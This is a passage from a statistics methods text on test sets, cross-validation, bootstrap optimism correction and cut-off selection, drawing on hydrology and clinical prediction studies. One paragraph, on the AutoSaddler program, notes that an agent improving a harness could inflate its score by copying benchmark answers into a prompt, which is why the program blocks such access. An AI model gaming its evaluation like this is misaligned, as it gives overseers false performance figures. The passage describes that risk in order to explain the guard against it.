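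Splitting a record by time leaves it to chance which kinds of event fall into each part. Maier, Zheng and colleagues (2023) describe this weakness for models of rivers and other environmental systems in *On how data are partitioned in model development and evaluation*. Modellers commonly develop a model on the first 60% or 70% of a record and evaluate it on the rest. If the early years were dry and the later ones wet, they calibrate on low flows and test on floods. Maier and colleagues want both parts to cover every type of event in the record, and they describe methods that sort events by type and divide each type between the two parts. These methods are hard to use with models that track a quantity from one day to the next, such as the water stored in the soil, because such models need an unbroken sequence of days.

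Whether the weakness matters depends on the claim. To claim that a model handles the conditions seen in the record, an evaluator should test it on a balanced sample of those conditions. To claim that it will handle next year, the evaluator should test it on later years, even unusual ones, since future years may be unusual too. Maier and colleagues call these two abilities in-sample and out-of-sample generalization, and regard the first as a precondition for the second.

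### Fixing the plan, guarding the labels and running the test once

The evaluator next writes a plan that specifies the metric, the exclusion rules, the method for calculating the interval, and the rule for choosing the final system from the calibration scores. The plan should also define which technical failures justify a rerun, such as a crash halfway through, so that the evaluator can't rerun the test because of a disappointing score. Sauer and colleagues mention a published template for preregistering predictive models, which means depositing the plan publicly before the analysis. They also recommend reporting checklists, such as REFORMS or, for clinical prediction models, TRIPOD+AI.

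A plan does not stop anyone from looking at the test labels, so access to them has to be controlled separately. In a small team, one colleague can keep the labels, score the finished system's outputs and send back a single number. Where software does the tuning, the restriction has to cover it as well. In *AutoSaddler*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a program in which AI agents improve another agent by rewriting its harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code around the language model. They divide the tasks into training, development and test sets. The agents that write changes can edit the harness's source files but cannot open the evaluation code or the benchmark data. Without that restriction, an agent could raise its score by copying answers into a prompt. The program returns the candidate with the best development score, and the team runs it once on the test set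 and makes no changes in response.

Because the test is run only once, a developer whose grader scores 74% can either publish that score or improve the grader and test it on new answers. Testing it again on the old answers would begin to turn the test set into calibration data.

### How large the test set should be

A single run on n independent items gives an accuracy with a 95% interval of about ±1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy. Solving for n gives the number of items needed for a half-width h:

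n = a(1 − a) × (1.96/h)².

At 80% accuracy, 100 items give ±7.8 points. A half-width of 3 points needs 0.16 × (1.96/0.03)², or about 680 items.

| Test items | Half-width at 80% accuracy (points) | Half-width at 90% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| 680 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 1,500 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6,100 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many items. For related cases, the evaluator should put the reduced number into the formula. The 100 answers from 20 students count as 45 independent ones, so their interval is about ±12 points. The formula fails when measured accuracy is near 100%. A grader that marks all 100 test answers correctly would get an interval of zero width, yet a grader with a true accuracy of 97% has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 100 answers. Wilson's interval, which most statistical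 software offers, avoids this problem.

The developer of the grader has only 200 answers, and any answer in the test set can't be used to choose among the settings. Suppose one setting is 85% accurate, another is 80% accurate, and they mark 16% of the answers differently. Calibrating on all 200 answers would identify the better setting about 96% of the time, and calibrating on 100 would identify it about 90% of the time. Setting aside half of the answers therefore modestly reduces the chance of choosing the better setting, and it gives an accuracy estimate that is good to within 8 points.

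The test-set score can be less accurate than the biased one when the settings are very similar. If the 20 settings are equally good and their scores are independent, the best score on all 200 answers has a root-mean-square error of 5.5 points and is nearly always too high. The score of one chosen setting on 100 fresh answers has an error of 4.0 points, in either direction. If the scores correlate at 0.5, the error of the best score falls to 4.4 points. Above a correlation of about 0.64, where any two settings disagree on fewer than about 12% of the answers, the biased score is on average closer to the truth than the test-set score. For a handful of nearly identical prompts, a test set of 100 answers may therefore not make the reported figure more accurate, but it does make the interval around the figure valid and protects against bias from candidates that nobody counted.

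### The objection that a test set wastes data

The 100 test answers could have improved the grader, so a researcher with little data may be reluctant to set them aside. Sauer and colleagues distinguish two ways of holding data out. With a temporary holdout, the researcher builds a system on one part of the data, tests it on the other, and then rebuilds it on everything by the same recipe. The final system uses all the data, and the reported figure slightly understates its accuracy because it describes a system built from less. With a permanent holdout, the researcher puts the tested system into use without rebuilding it. The reported figure is unbiased for that system, but the system is a little worse than it could have been. Sauer and colleagues recommend a permanent holdout only for large datasets or where repeating the whole process is impractical or impossible.

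Hand-written prompts belong to the second group. Nobody can repeat the process of writing a prompt exactly on a new set of answers, and Sauer and colleagues note that people may not remember which options they tried. This rules out most forms of resampling, the usual remedy for scarce data, because they repeat the tuning many times. The grader's developer is therefore better off with a permanent holdout, unless a program does the tuning.

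### The dispute in hydrology

Hydrologists have argued about this objection for longer than most, and some now advise against holding data out. Their models use rainfall and temperature to simulate the flow of a river from its catchment, the area of land it drains. Many of the parameters cannot be measured, so modellers adjust them until the simulated flow matches the recorded flow. They usually check the model with a split-sample test, calibrating on one part of the record and validating on another.

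Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, built this check into a general scheme in which harder modelling tasks require harder tests. Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Note*, list its four levels. The modeller tests the model on another period, on a neighbouring catchment, on a period with a contrasting climate (for example, dry years after calibration on wet ones), or on a neighbouring catchment with a contrasting climate. These levels correspond to splits by time, by source and by condition. Klemeš wanted to test models in situations as close as possible to their practical use, and he described the power of the tests as modest, since passing them is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate.

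Three decades later, Arsenault, Brissette and Martel (2018), in *The hazards of split-sample validation in hydrological model calibration*, argued that holding back data for validation makes models worse. They tested two models, one with 6 parameters and one with 21, on three North American catchments. In each case they set aside an 8-year test period and calibrated on 1 to 16 of the other years, in many random combinations, and repeated this 30 times. Calibrating on all 16 years gave the best results in the test period. Splitting also led modellers to discard good parameter values because the validation years differed from the calibration years. Arsenault and colleagues had chosen catchments whose flow showed no trend over time, and they limit their advice to "certain conditions".

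Shen, Tolson and Mai (2022), in *Time to Update the Split-Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with two models, 463 catchments across the United States and 50 ways of splitting the data. They simulated building a model in a given year, using the data recorded up to then for calibration and validation, and tested the model on later years. The common practice of calibrating on older data and validating on newer data gave inferior results in every analysis. The most robust choice was to calibrate on all the data available at the time and skip validation. Bierkens (2022), an editor of the journal that published the study, found it convincing and expected it to shake up hydrologic practice, but added that the conclusion needs testing with other types of model.

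The advice to skip validation and the earlier advice to keep a test set address different questions. Klemeš's test estimates how well one model will do outside its calibration data, so that somebody can decide whether to rely on it. Shen and colleagues estimate, over hundreds of catchments, which way of using a record produces the best model for the years that follow. Their evidence comes from a test set of later years that no model had used. A modeller who follows their advice literally will probably get a better model of a river but will have no independent measurement of its accuracy.

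Shen and colleagues also examined how reliably each way of splitting the data predicts whether a model will succeed or fail in the later years, which is close to what Klemeš wanted from a test. They still recommend using the full record. But their test years came from the same catchments as the calibration data, so the experiment covers only the easiest of Klemeš's levels. It cannot show how a model would perform on a neighbouring river or in a climate outside the record.

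Hydrologists can often do without a separate validation period, because a model with few parameters cannot fit much of the noise in a long record. Sixteen years of daily flows are about 5,800 values, and the smaller of Arsenault's two models has 6 parameters. By the regression formula for optimism, its apparent error would be too low by about 0.2% of the noise variance, and that of the model with 21 parameters by about 0.7%. The real figures are higher, because each day's flow resembles the previous day's, but they are still small. Nicolle and colleagues rely on this small optimism in a test that deliberately reuses the data. They calibrate a model on the whole record, compute its error for each year, and look for a relation between the error and that year's temperature, rainfall or humidity. On 21 French catchments, the relations were very similar to those from a much more laborious series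 of split-sample tests. A comparison with leave-one-out calibration supported the assumption that a single year has little weight in a long record, but they consider the method unsuitable for records shorter than about 20 years.

Modellers can test a model on held-out data and still use all the data in the final version by validating first and rebuilding afterwards. Shen's doctoral thesis, *Rethinking the Split-Sample Approach in Hydrological Model Calibration*, recommends rebuilding the model on all available data after the validation experiments and before putting it to use. Maier and colleagues suggest a similar procedure, provided the first step shows no sign of overfitting. This is the same temporary holdout, and the accuracy to report is the one measured in the first step.

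The grader's developer could do the same if a program chose the setting. The program would choose a setting using 100 answers, the developer would measure the grader's accuracy at that setting on the other 100, and the program would then choose again using all 200. The final setting might differ from the one tested, so the measured accuracy would reflect the program's method of choosing and only approximate the grader's accuracy at the final setting.

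## Cross-validation and bootstrap correction when data are scarce

When data are scarce, even a temporary holdout gives an imprecise accuracy estimate. A 70/30 split of 200 cases leaves only 60 for testing, so the 95% interval around an accuracy of 80% is about ±10 percentage points. Resampling methods repeatedly build and test the system on different parts of the same data, so that every case contributes to both.

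### Cross-validating a fixed recipe

The simplest case is a recipe that a program can apply to any set of labelled cases without comparing candidates, such as a regression on five predictors chosen in advance. The procedure is k-fold cross-validation, usually with k equal to 5 or 10:

1. Divide the cases at random into k groups (folds) of equal size, keeping related cases together.
2. Leave out the first fold and apply the whole recipe to the other k − 1.
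3. Score the resulting system on the fold left out.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other folds.
5. Average the k scores and report the average.
6. Apply the recipe to all the cases to get the system that people will use.

The k temporary systems are built only to produce the estimate. Simon recommends publishing and using the model built on all the samples, and points out that the cross-validated error measures the algorithm for building models, not any one model. Ten-fold cross-validation therefore estimates how well that algorithm performs on average with 90% of the data, which is usually slightly worse than with all of it.

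Researchers often want to know the accuracy of one particular fitted model instead. *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) proves that, in ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error for given feature values. A low cross-validated error is thus evidence that the recipe works well, but not that this particular fit is better than the recipe's usual fit. *Estimating misclassification error*, a simulation study of classifiers, likewise advises against using cross-validation to estimate the error of one trained classifier. Estimating the accuracy of a particular model requires a permanent holdout.

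### How many folds and how many repeats

Leaving out one case at a time gives the largest possible training sets, but many textbooks and papers warn that the result is highly variable and recommend ten folds. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, dispute the warning. For R independent repeats of k-fold cross-validation, each with a new random division into folds, they show that

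variance of the estimate = V(m) + N/R.

V(m) is the variance from which cases happened to be in the sample, and it depends on the training size m. N is the extra variance from dividing the cases into folds at random. When no small group of cases has much joint influence on the result, V(m) is about the same for any number of folds, and leaving out one case at a time generally gives the lowest variance because it involves no random division.

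That condition may fail for a recipe that picks a few genes from thousands using a few dozen patients, where one patient can change the whole selection. O'Connell and Speiser checked their formulas on a smooth prediction method with 250 to 1,000 cases, so their result doesn't show whether the condition holds for such recipes. Their result also has an exception for the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ordinary k-fold cross-validation compares only positives and negatives in the same fold, so with more folds it uses fewer pairs, and N grows.

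Five or ten folds with repeats remain a reasonable default. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) reports a consensus that ten-fold cross-validation, repeated or not, generally gives reliable point estimates, and *Estimating misclassification error* mentions 10 to 30 repeats as the accepted number for small datasets. Collins and colleagues warn against trying several values of k and keeping the one with the best result. Repeats reduce only the noise from random splitting (N/R), so a figure that barely changes from one repeat to the next can still be far from the truth if the sample is unusual.

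### Selecting features outside the loop

The classic mistake is to choose the features using all the cases and then cross-validate only the fitting. This is how Simon got near-perfect predictions from random numbers. In *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) measured the effect on real cancer data from which other teams had already reported very low error rates.

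One dataset had measurements of 2,000 genes in 62 colon tissue samples, 40 from tumours and 22 normal. Ambroise and McLachlan built a linear classifier by repeatedly adding the gene that gave the lowest leave-one-out error. With three genes that error was 6.5%, matching another team's published figure. They then ran ten-fold cross-validation on the whole process, selecting the genes again for each fold without using the left-out samples. The error rose to about 15% for any set of more than seven genes. On a leukaemia dataset with 72 samples and 7,129 genes, the error rose from zero to about 5%. Even the higher figures are probably a little too low, because they first used all the samples to cut each dataset to 400 genes, which saved computing time.

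They also shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times, which destroys any real connection between genes and tumours. This time they used a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. When they selected the genes outside the cross-validation loop, the error was about 10% with eight genes and nearly zero with 128. When they selected them inside the loop, the error was between 40% and 45%, close to the roughly 46% expected from a classifier that guesses in proportion to the class sizes.

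Repeated random splits do not remove the bias if the features were chosen using all the samples. The team that published the 6.5% figure also tested its three genes on 200 random divisions of the colon samples into training and test sets, and got an average error of 10.7%. This estimate was still biased, because the team had used every test sample to choose the genes. Dropping difficult samples does not solve the problem either. When Ambroise and McLachlan deleted six colon samples with doubtful labels, the bias almost vanished, but they gave this little weight because any rule will look good without the samples that are hard to classify.

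Four years later, *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* still found the mistake of selecting features before the split in a fairly large number of publications. How much it inflates accuracy depends mainly on the number of features per case. Roth found that it raised the AUC by only 0.001 on average in 72 datasets with fewer features than cases. In 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten cases, the average rise was 0.018, and it reached 0.10 in some datasets with about as many features as cases. A researcher with 20 features and 2,000 patients can expect little inflation, but one with 2,000 genes and 62 patients can't trust the result.

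### Reporting the tuned score

A researcher can select features correctly and still go wrong by choosing settings outside the cross-validation loop, usually by running cross-validation for each candidate setting, keeping the setting with the lowest error, and publishing that error. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits Stone with first separating the use of cross-validation to choose a model from its use to assess one.

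Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the effect of using one cross-validation run both to choose a classifier's setting and to estimate its error. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 random gene values unrelated to the class. One of their classifiers, shrunken centroids, pulls each class's average profile towards the overall mean, then assigns a sample to the class with the closer average. A single setting controls the strength of the pull. For each dataset, they chose the setting with the lowest ten-fold error, built the classifier with it, and tested it on 20,000 new samples.

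| Classifier tuned on random data | Average cross-validated error | Average true error | Datasets with cross-validated error below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% | 18.5% |
| Support vector machine | 41.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% |

About one researcher in five would therefore have seen an accuracy above 70% on pure noise. For the support vector machine, Varma and Simon chose the genes again inside every fold and tuned only two settings outside it, so the remaining bias comes from that tuning alone.

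### Nested cross-validation

Varma and Simon's remedy is to treat the tuning as part of the recipe and cross-validate the two together. The inner loop chooses the settings, and the outer loop tests the result on cases that the inner loop never used:

1. Divide the cases into K outer folds and set the first one aside.
2. Divide the remaining cases into J inner folds. For each candidate setting, run J-fold cross-validation on them, including any feature selection.
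3. Choose the setting with the best inner score and build a system with it on all the remaining cases.
4. Score that system on the outer fold set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other outer fold, and report the average of the K outer scores.
6. Run steps 2 and 3 on the full dataset to get the final system.

In nested cross-validation, tuning often chooses different settings in different outer folds. This is not a problem, because the reported figure describes the whole procedure of tuning and then building the system. A researcher who picks the setting from the best-scoring outer fold, or who runs several procedures and reports the one with the best outer average, is selecting on the test data again.

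On the random data, the nested error for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2%, against a true error of 50.0%. Varma and Simon also made datasets in which 10 of the 6,000 genes differed between the classes, and there the nested error for the support vector machine was 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%. They attributed both excesses to the outer loop, which trained each classifier on 39 samples instead of 40. This may explain the second excess but not the first, since the amount of training data makes no difference when there is nothing to learn. A more likely cause of the first is that leaving one sample out of a balanced set leaves its class with 19 samples against 20, which biases the classifier towards the wrong class.

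Nested cross-validation takes a lot of computing. With 10 outer folds, 5 inner folds and 20 settings, the program builds 10 × (20 × 5 + 1) = 1,010 systems before the final one. The 20-setting grader is an exception because it needs no training. The developer can run every setting on all 200 answers once and store the 4,000 marks. For each fold of 20 answers, the program then finds the setting that scores best on the other 180 and looks up its marks on the 20, so the inner loop needs no folds of its own. However, nested cross-validation helps less when a prompt is the only thing tuned.

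The extra loop isn't always worth it. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict a chemical's activity from its structure, notes that the bias may be negligible when a researcher compares only a few stable models. This agrees with the small effect of hand tuning on cross-validated scores in the COMPANION data. The same study shows that a single loop can also be right by accident, because leaving out more cases per round makes the estimate more pessimistic, which offsets the optimism from selection. In its example, the estimated error was too low with 40% of the cases left out and too high with 80% left out. A share in between would have given the correct error, but it depends on the dataset, the modelling method and the number of models tried, so nobody can know it in advance.

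### The bootstrap optimism correction

Cross-validation keeps the test cases away from the system. The bootstrap correction instead lets the system see everything, estimates the optimism that results, and subtracts it. Collins and colleagues set out the steps for clinical prediction models:

1. Build the system on all n cases and record its apparent performance.
2. Draw n cases at random from the data with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all. This is a bootstrap sample.
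3. Apply the whole recipe to the bootstrap sample, including any feature selection and tuning.
4. Score the resulting system on the bootstrap sample and again on the original data. The first score minus the second is one estimate of the optimism.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 500 times and average the estimates.
6. Subtract the average optimism from the apparent performance.

Bootstrap correction uses the sample in place of the population, and each bootstrap sample in place of the original sample. Like cross-validation, it evaluates the model-building process, but the model whose performance it corrects is built from all the cases.

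Collins and colleagues compared apparent, split-sample and bootstrap-corrected estimates of accuracy using data from 20,207 trauma patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They fitted logistic regressions to estimate the probability of death from four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten made of random noise. A model built on all the patients had an AUC of 0.815. They then repeated the analysis on 500 random subsets at each of several sizes, from 200 to 10,000 patients. In small subsets, the apparent AUC ranged from about 0.7 to almost 1. With 200 patients, a random 70/30 split gave test results that were highly variable and on average too low, because it left only 140 patients for building the model, which was too few. The bootstrap-corrected estimates came closest to 0.815.

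### Where the correction failed

Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, tried the same correction on a very different problem, predicting suicide within 90 days of an outpatient mental health visit. They used over a hundred predictors from the records of seven US health systems. The development data covered 9.6 million visits from 2009 to 2014, of which only 2,318 preceded a suicide. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, each built on a random part of the data. They compared their internal estimates of the model's performance with its performance on 3.8 million visits from 2015 to 2017.

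| Estimate for the model built on all development visits | AUC | Share of suicides among the 10% of visits with the highest risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap optimism correction | 0.878 | 63.2% |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.832 | 50.5% |
| Later visits, 2015–2017 | 0.811 | 53.0% |

A health system relying on the bootstrap figure would have expected to flag 63 of every 100 visits that preceded a suicide, but would have flagged 53. The 95% interval for the bootstrap AUC (0.861 to 0.890) did not overlap the interval for the AUC on the later visits (0.768 to 0.849).

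Coley and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in step 4. A bootstrap sample contains on average 63.2% of the original cases, so when the program scores the bootstrap system on the original data, most of the test cases are ones the system was trained on. As an extreme example, suppose a classifier memorizes every training case and guesses at random on the rest, so that its true error is 50% and its apparent error is zero. On the original data, a bootstrap version correctly classifies the 63.2% of cases it was trained on and gets half of the remaining 36.8% wrong, for an error of 18.4%. The estimated optimism is therefore 18.4 points instead of 50, which makes the corrected error 18.4% instead of 50%.

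Some versions of the bootstrap reduce this problem by scoring each system only on the cases missing from its bootstrap sample and mixing in some of the apparent error. The .632 estimator gives the error on the left-out cases a fixed weight of 0.632, so it would put the memorizing classifier's error at 31.6%. The .632+ estimator, which Ambroise and McLachlan used alongside ten-fold cross-validation, raises the weight as overfitting gets worse. For this classifier the weight reaches 1, which gives the correct estimate of 50%. Coley and colleagues worry that both versions would be too optimistic for data like theirs, because both still use the apparent error, but they did not test either.

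Their forests memorized much less than the imaginary classifier, and the study cannot separate the effects of the method, the rarity of suicide, the sample size and the number of predictors. Two other explanations are less convincing. The team chose the forest's settings once, not again in each bootstrap sample, but the cross-validated figure had the same defect because it was the best score among the 12 combinations tried. Patients and care also changed between the two periods, which would lower the later AUC but would not explain why the two internal estimates differed by 0.046.

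### Choosing a procedure

The bootstrap worked for the logistic regressions in the trauma data because they had 14 predictors and a fixed form, so they could not memorize individual patients. With flexible methods such as random forests, cross-validation is safer because it never scores a system on cases used to build it. Coley and colleagues recommend checking any bootstrap estimate in a setting like theirs against an out-of-sample estimate.

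The table assumes 20 candidate settings, and 5 inner folds wherever a procedure includes tuning. It does not include the computation for building a final system on all the data.

| Procedure | What the figure describes | Systems to build | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | A fixed recipe, using 90% of the data | 10 | Recipes with nothing left to tune |
| Nested cross-validation, 10 outer folds | The recipe including its tuning, using 90% of the data | 1,010 | Automated tuning or feature selection on small data |
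| Bootstrap correction, 500 samples | The recipe including its tuning, using all the data | 50,500 (500 without tuning) | Simple regressions with few predictors |
| Permanent holdout | One particular system | 101 | Choices made by hand, or very large datasets |

With millions of cases, holding data out may barely reduce the model's accuracy. Coley and colleagues also built a random forest on half of the patients, and on the later visits it had an AUC of 0.814, no worse than the forest built on all of them. But the held-out half gave a less precise estimate, with an interval 36% wider than the one from cross-validation.

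### Expert forecasts and questions that nobody can replace

In some fields, people cannot get fresh test cases even with time and money. Cooke's method combines the forecasts of several experts. The experts first answer questions whose answers the analyst already knows. The analyst scores each expert on informativeness and on statistical accuracy, meaning how well the expert's stated uncertainty fits the true answers. The analyst then uses these scores to weight the experts' forecasts on the questions of interest. Practitioners call the weighted combination the Decision Maker.

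The analyst then usually scores the Decision Maker on the same questions that set the weights. TU Delft's *In-sample validation*, a page from an online course on the method, calls this "in-sample" and explains that validating on external data would require the experts to answer other questions, which is often impossible. An expert who did well on these questions by luck gets more weight, and the same luck then raises the Decision Maker's score.

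The course recommends splitting the questions into a training set, used to set the weights, and a test set, used to score the combination. This requires no new answers from the experts. With ten questions there are 252 ways to choose five for training, and a program can try them all and average the results. The 252 results are far from independent, because they reuse the same ten questions, and each test uses only five of them. The average also measures the performance of a Decision Maker whose weights come from five questions, while the one in use has weights from all ten.

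### Why the fold scores are not independent

The k fold scores come from overlapping data, but people often calculate a confidence interval from their spread as if the scores were separate measurements. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their cases, and each case is used to test one system and train the other four, so an unusual case affects all five scores.

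Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani simulated a classification problem with 90 cases and 1,000 features, of which only four mattered. When they treated the errors on individual cases as independent, their intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%. The intervals would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. They propose a method that takes more computation and measures how far cross-validation estimates typically fall from the truth. They call it nested cross-validation, but it is designed to produce better intervals and does not correct for tuning.

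Roth tested the usual 95% interval for five-fold cross-validation on more than 1,700 real datasets. This interval takes the standard deviation of the five fold scores, divides it by √5 and multiplies by 1.96. It contained the score from a separate half of the data only 55% of the time. Part of the shortfall arises because five values are few and the separate half gives a noisy measure of true accuracy. Even if the folds were independent and both scores equally noisy, the interval would contain the score from the separate half only about 76% of the time. Dependence between the folds probably accounts for most of the remaining gap. Using 2.78, the correct multiplier for five independent values, raised the coverage to 70%. In a second comparison, using 1.96 without dividing by √5 raised it to about 87%, and Roth recommends this deliberately wide interval.

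The spread between repeats of cross-validation does not measure how much the score would change with another sample of patients. O'Connell and Speiser point out that it measures only the noise from dividing the data, which becomes negligible beside the total variance as the sample grows. A researcher who reports "0.83 ± 0.002 over 100 repeats" has shown little more than that the random division has a small effect on the score.

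### Populations outside the data

Every resampling method draws its test cases from the same data as its training cases, so none can reveal that a system will fail on a different population. Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which predicted influenza outbreaks accurately for several years and then suddenly got their timing and intensity wrong. Collins and colleagues cite an independent UK evaluation that found the Framingham score overestimated the risk of heart disease for men of all ages.

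Random folds can hide changes over time even when the data contain them. Roth compared random folds with tests on later data in 14 datasets with real timestamps, keeping the training sizes equal. Random folds gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average, but the difference was positive in only 57% of the datasets, and most of the average came from a few in which the patterns change, such as credit card fraud. In 92 datasets of currency prices, where the past helps little in predicting the future, random folds gave no advantage.

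When the data come from several hospitals or regions, a researcher can leave out one whole source at a time instead of a random fold. Collins and colleagues call this internal-external cross-validation. Researchers used it to test a model for predicting which COVID-19 patients would deteriorate, with data on 74,944 people from nine UK regions. They built the model on eight regions and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each region. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. This is good evidence that the model would work in another UK region at that time, but much weaker evidence about another country or a later variant of the virus.

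## Setting thresholds, probabilities and prediction sets

Cross-validation and the bootstrap repeat the whole procedure for building a system. Many teams instead build a model, freeze it, and then adjust its output. They choose the score above which a result counts as positive, correct the model's probabilities, or replace its single answer with a set of possible answers. Practitioners usually call this stage "calibration", and they often do it with whatever labelled data remain, which may be the data they also need for testing.

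### Choosing a cut-off

Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. If sick people tend to score higher, lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. When nobody has worked that out, researchers commonly choose the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. They then report the sensitivity and specificity at that cut-off for the same patients they used to choose it.

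Both figures are then too high on average. Suppose the best cut-off in the population is 110, but a small sample happens to contain sick patients with scores of 108 and 109 and no healthy patient between 107 and 110. In that sample, lowering the cut-off to 108 catches two more sick patients without reducing specificity, and maximising the Youden index favours cut-offs that exploit such gaps. In the population, some healthy people do score 108 or 109, so the lower cut-off will reduce specificity in the next sample.

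Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, measured the effect by simulation. Test results averaged 100 in healthy people and 120 in sick people, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, so the best cut-off was 110 and the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%. The team drew 2,000 samples of each size and chose a new cut-off for each sample. The median sensitivity and specificity were both 90% with 40 patients, half of them sick, and 86% with 200 patients. The figure for 40 patients is coarse because sensitivity among 20 sick patients can only be a multiple of 5%. Even with 200 patients, the estimates were more than 5 points too high in 27% of the samples.

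Few studies have equal numbers of sick and healthy people, and the bias is larger for the measure that depends on the smaller group. When Leeflang and colleagues set the share of sick patients at 10%, the bias was 5.9 percentage points for sensitivity and 3.6 for specificity. At 90%, it was 2.2 for sensitivity and 6.7 for specificity.

The same pattern appears in data from real patients. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) pooled 100 studies of a nine-question depression questionnaire, with 44,503 participants, of whom about 10% had major depression. They treated the pooled participants as the full population, in which a cut-off of 8 or higher had the highest Youden index. They then drew 1,000 samples at each of four sizes and chose the best cut-off in each sample. The table compares their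 results with the simulated ones, ordered by the number of sick people. The figures from Levis and colleagues are means, and those from Leeflang and colleagues are medians.

| Sick people in the sample | Sample size | Source | Excess in reported sensitivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10 | 100 | Levis and colleagues | 6.4 |
| about 20 | 200 | Levis and colleagues | 4.9 |
| 20 | 40 | Leeflang and colleagues | 6 |
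| about 50 | 500 | Levis and colleagues | 2.2 |
| about 100 | 1,000 | Levis and colleagues | 1.8 |
| 100 | 200 | Leeflang and colleagues | 2 |

The excess depends far more on the number of sick people than on the total, so someone checking a paper should look for the size of the smaller group. Specificity in the depression samples was within a point of its true value because there were nine times as many people without depression as with it.

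The chosen cut-off was also unstable. In samples of 100 people it ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of the samples gave the correct value of 8. With 1,000 people it still ranged from 5 to 11. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. In 76% of these studies, the best cut-off differed from the standard one, and the researchers in 40% of those recommended their own value for their population. Many such differences between populations may be chance. When Levis and colleagues used the cut-off of 8 in every sample, average sensitivity and specificity were within a point of the truth at all four sizes. They advise researchers to report accuracy at every cut-off, not only at the best one. (Their value of 8 applies to a pool that mixed several kinds of diagnostic interview, and they do not recommend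 it to clinics.)

A researcher who has already chosen the cut-off from the data can try to correct the accuracy figures. Leeflang and colleagues tested several methods on samples of 40. One method assumes that test results follow a normal distribution and calculates accuracy from the means and standard deviations. It gave 85% instead of the true 84% when the assumption held. When the distribution was skewed, it underestimated sensitivity by 2 to 13 points and overestimated specificity by 7 or 8, which was sometimes worse than no correction. Leave-one-out cross-validation of the cut-off, which needs no assumption about the distribution, gave a sensitivity between 2 points too low and 4 too high and a specificity 1 to 5 points too low.

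They also looked for the bias in five systematic reviews that included both studies with a cut-off fixed in advance and studies that chose it from their data. The difference was equivalent to reporting 87.4% for both measures instead of 84%. The confidence interval only just excluded no difference, and the two groups of studies may have differed in other ways, but the size of the difference agrees with the simulations.

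### A cut-off fixed before the test

The cut-off can come from the development data if the test patients are not used to choose it. Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, did this with 572 patients at a hospital in Vietnam, of whom 53 died. They trained six models on 429 patients. For each model they chose a cut-off from its predictions on the training patients, aiming for the highest specificity with at least 80% sensitivity. They then applied each cut-off unchanged to the other 143 patients.

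Their best model, a random forest, caught 11 of the 13 patients who died in the test set (84.6%), with a specificity of 70.8%. LightGBM caught only 7. A team that chose LightGBM's cut-off on the test patients could have lowered it until the model caught 11, with some loss of specificity, and the paper would have shown no shortfall.

Even with a clean procedure, the study has too few deaths to show whether the random forest meets the 80% target. The model caught 11 of the 13, and Wilson's 95% interval for that proportion runs from about 58% to 96%. Hoang and colleagues also regard their comparison with an established risk score, which caught 12 of the 13, as inconclusive.

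The random forest's cut-off was a predicted risk of 29%, although only 9.3% of the patients died. The team had given deaths extra weight in training because they were rare, which made all the models overstate the risk. The cut-off still worked because the team chose it using training predictions with the same distortion. But 29% would be the wrong risk to give a patient, and Hoang and colleagues write that the probabilities need recalibration.

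### Correcting stated probabilities

Probability calibration requires cases with both the model's predictions and the true outcomes. An analyst uses them to fit a curve that turns each predicted probability into a corrected one. The curve may have only one or two adjustable numbers, such as an intercept and a slope. Histogram binning is more flexible. It divides the predictions into ranges, or bins, and replaces every prediction in a bin with the observed frequency of the outcome in that bin.

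An analyst cannot tell whether the curve works by checking it on the cases used to fit it. Suppose 20 patients fall into one bin and 5 of them die. The corrected risk is 25%, and a check on the same 20 patients must agree exactly because it uses the same 5 deaths, although the true risk for such patients could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. Similarly, if an analyst fits a straight line to predictions and outcomes, corrects the predictions with it, and fits another line to the same cases, the new line always has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

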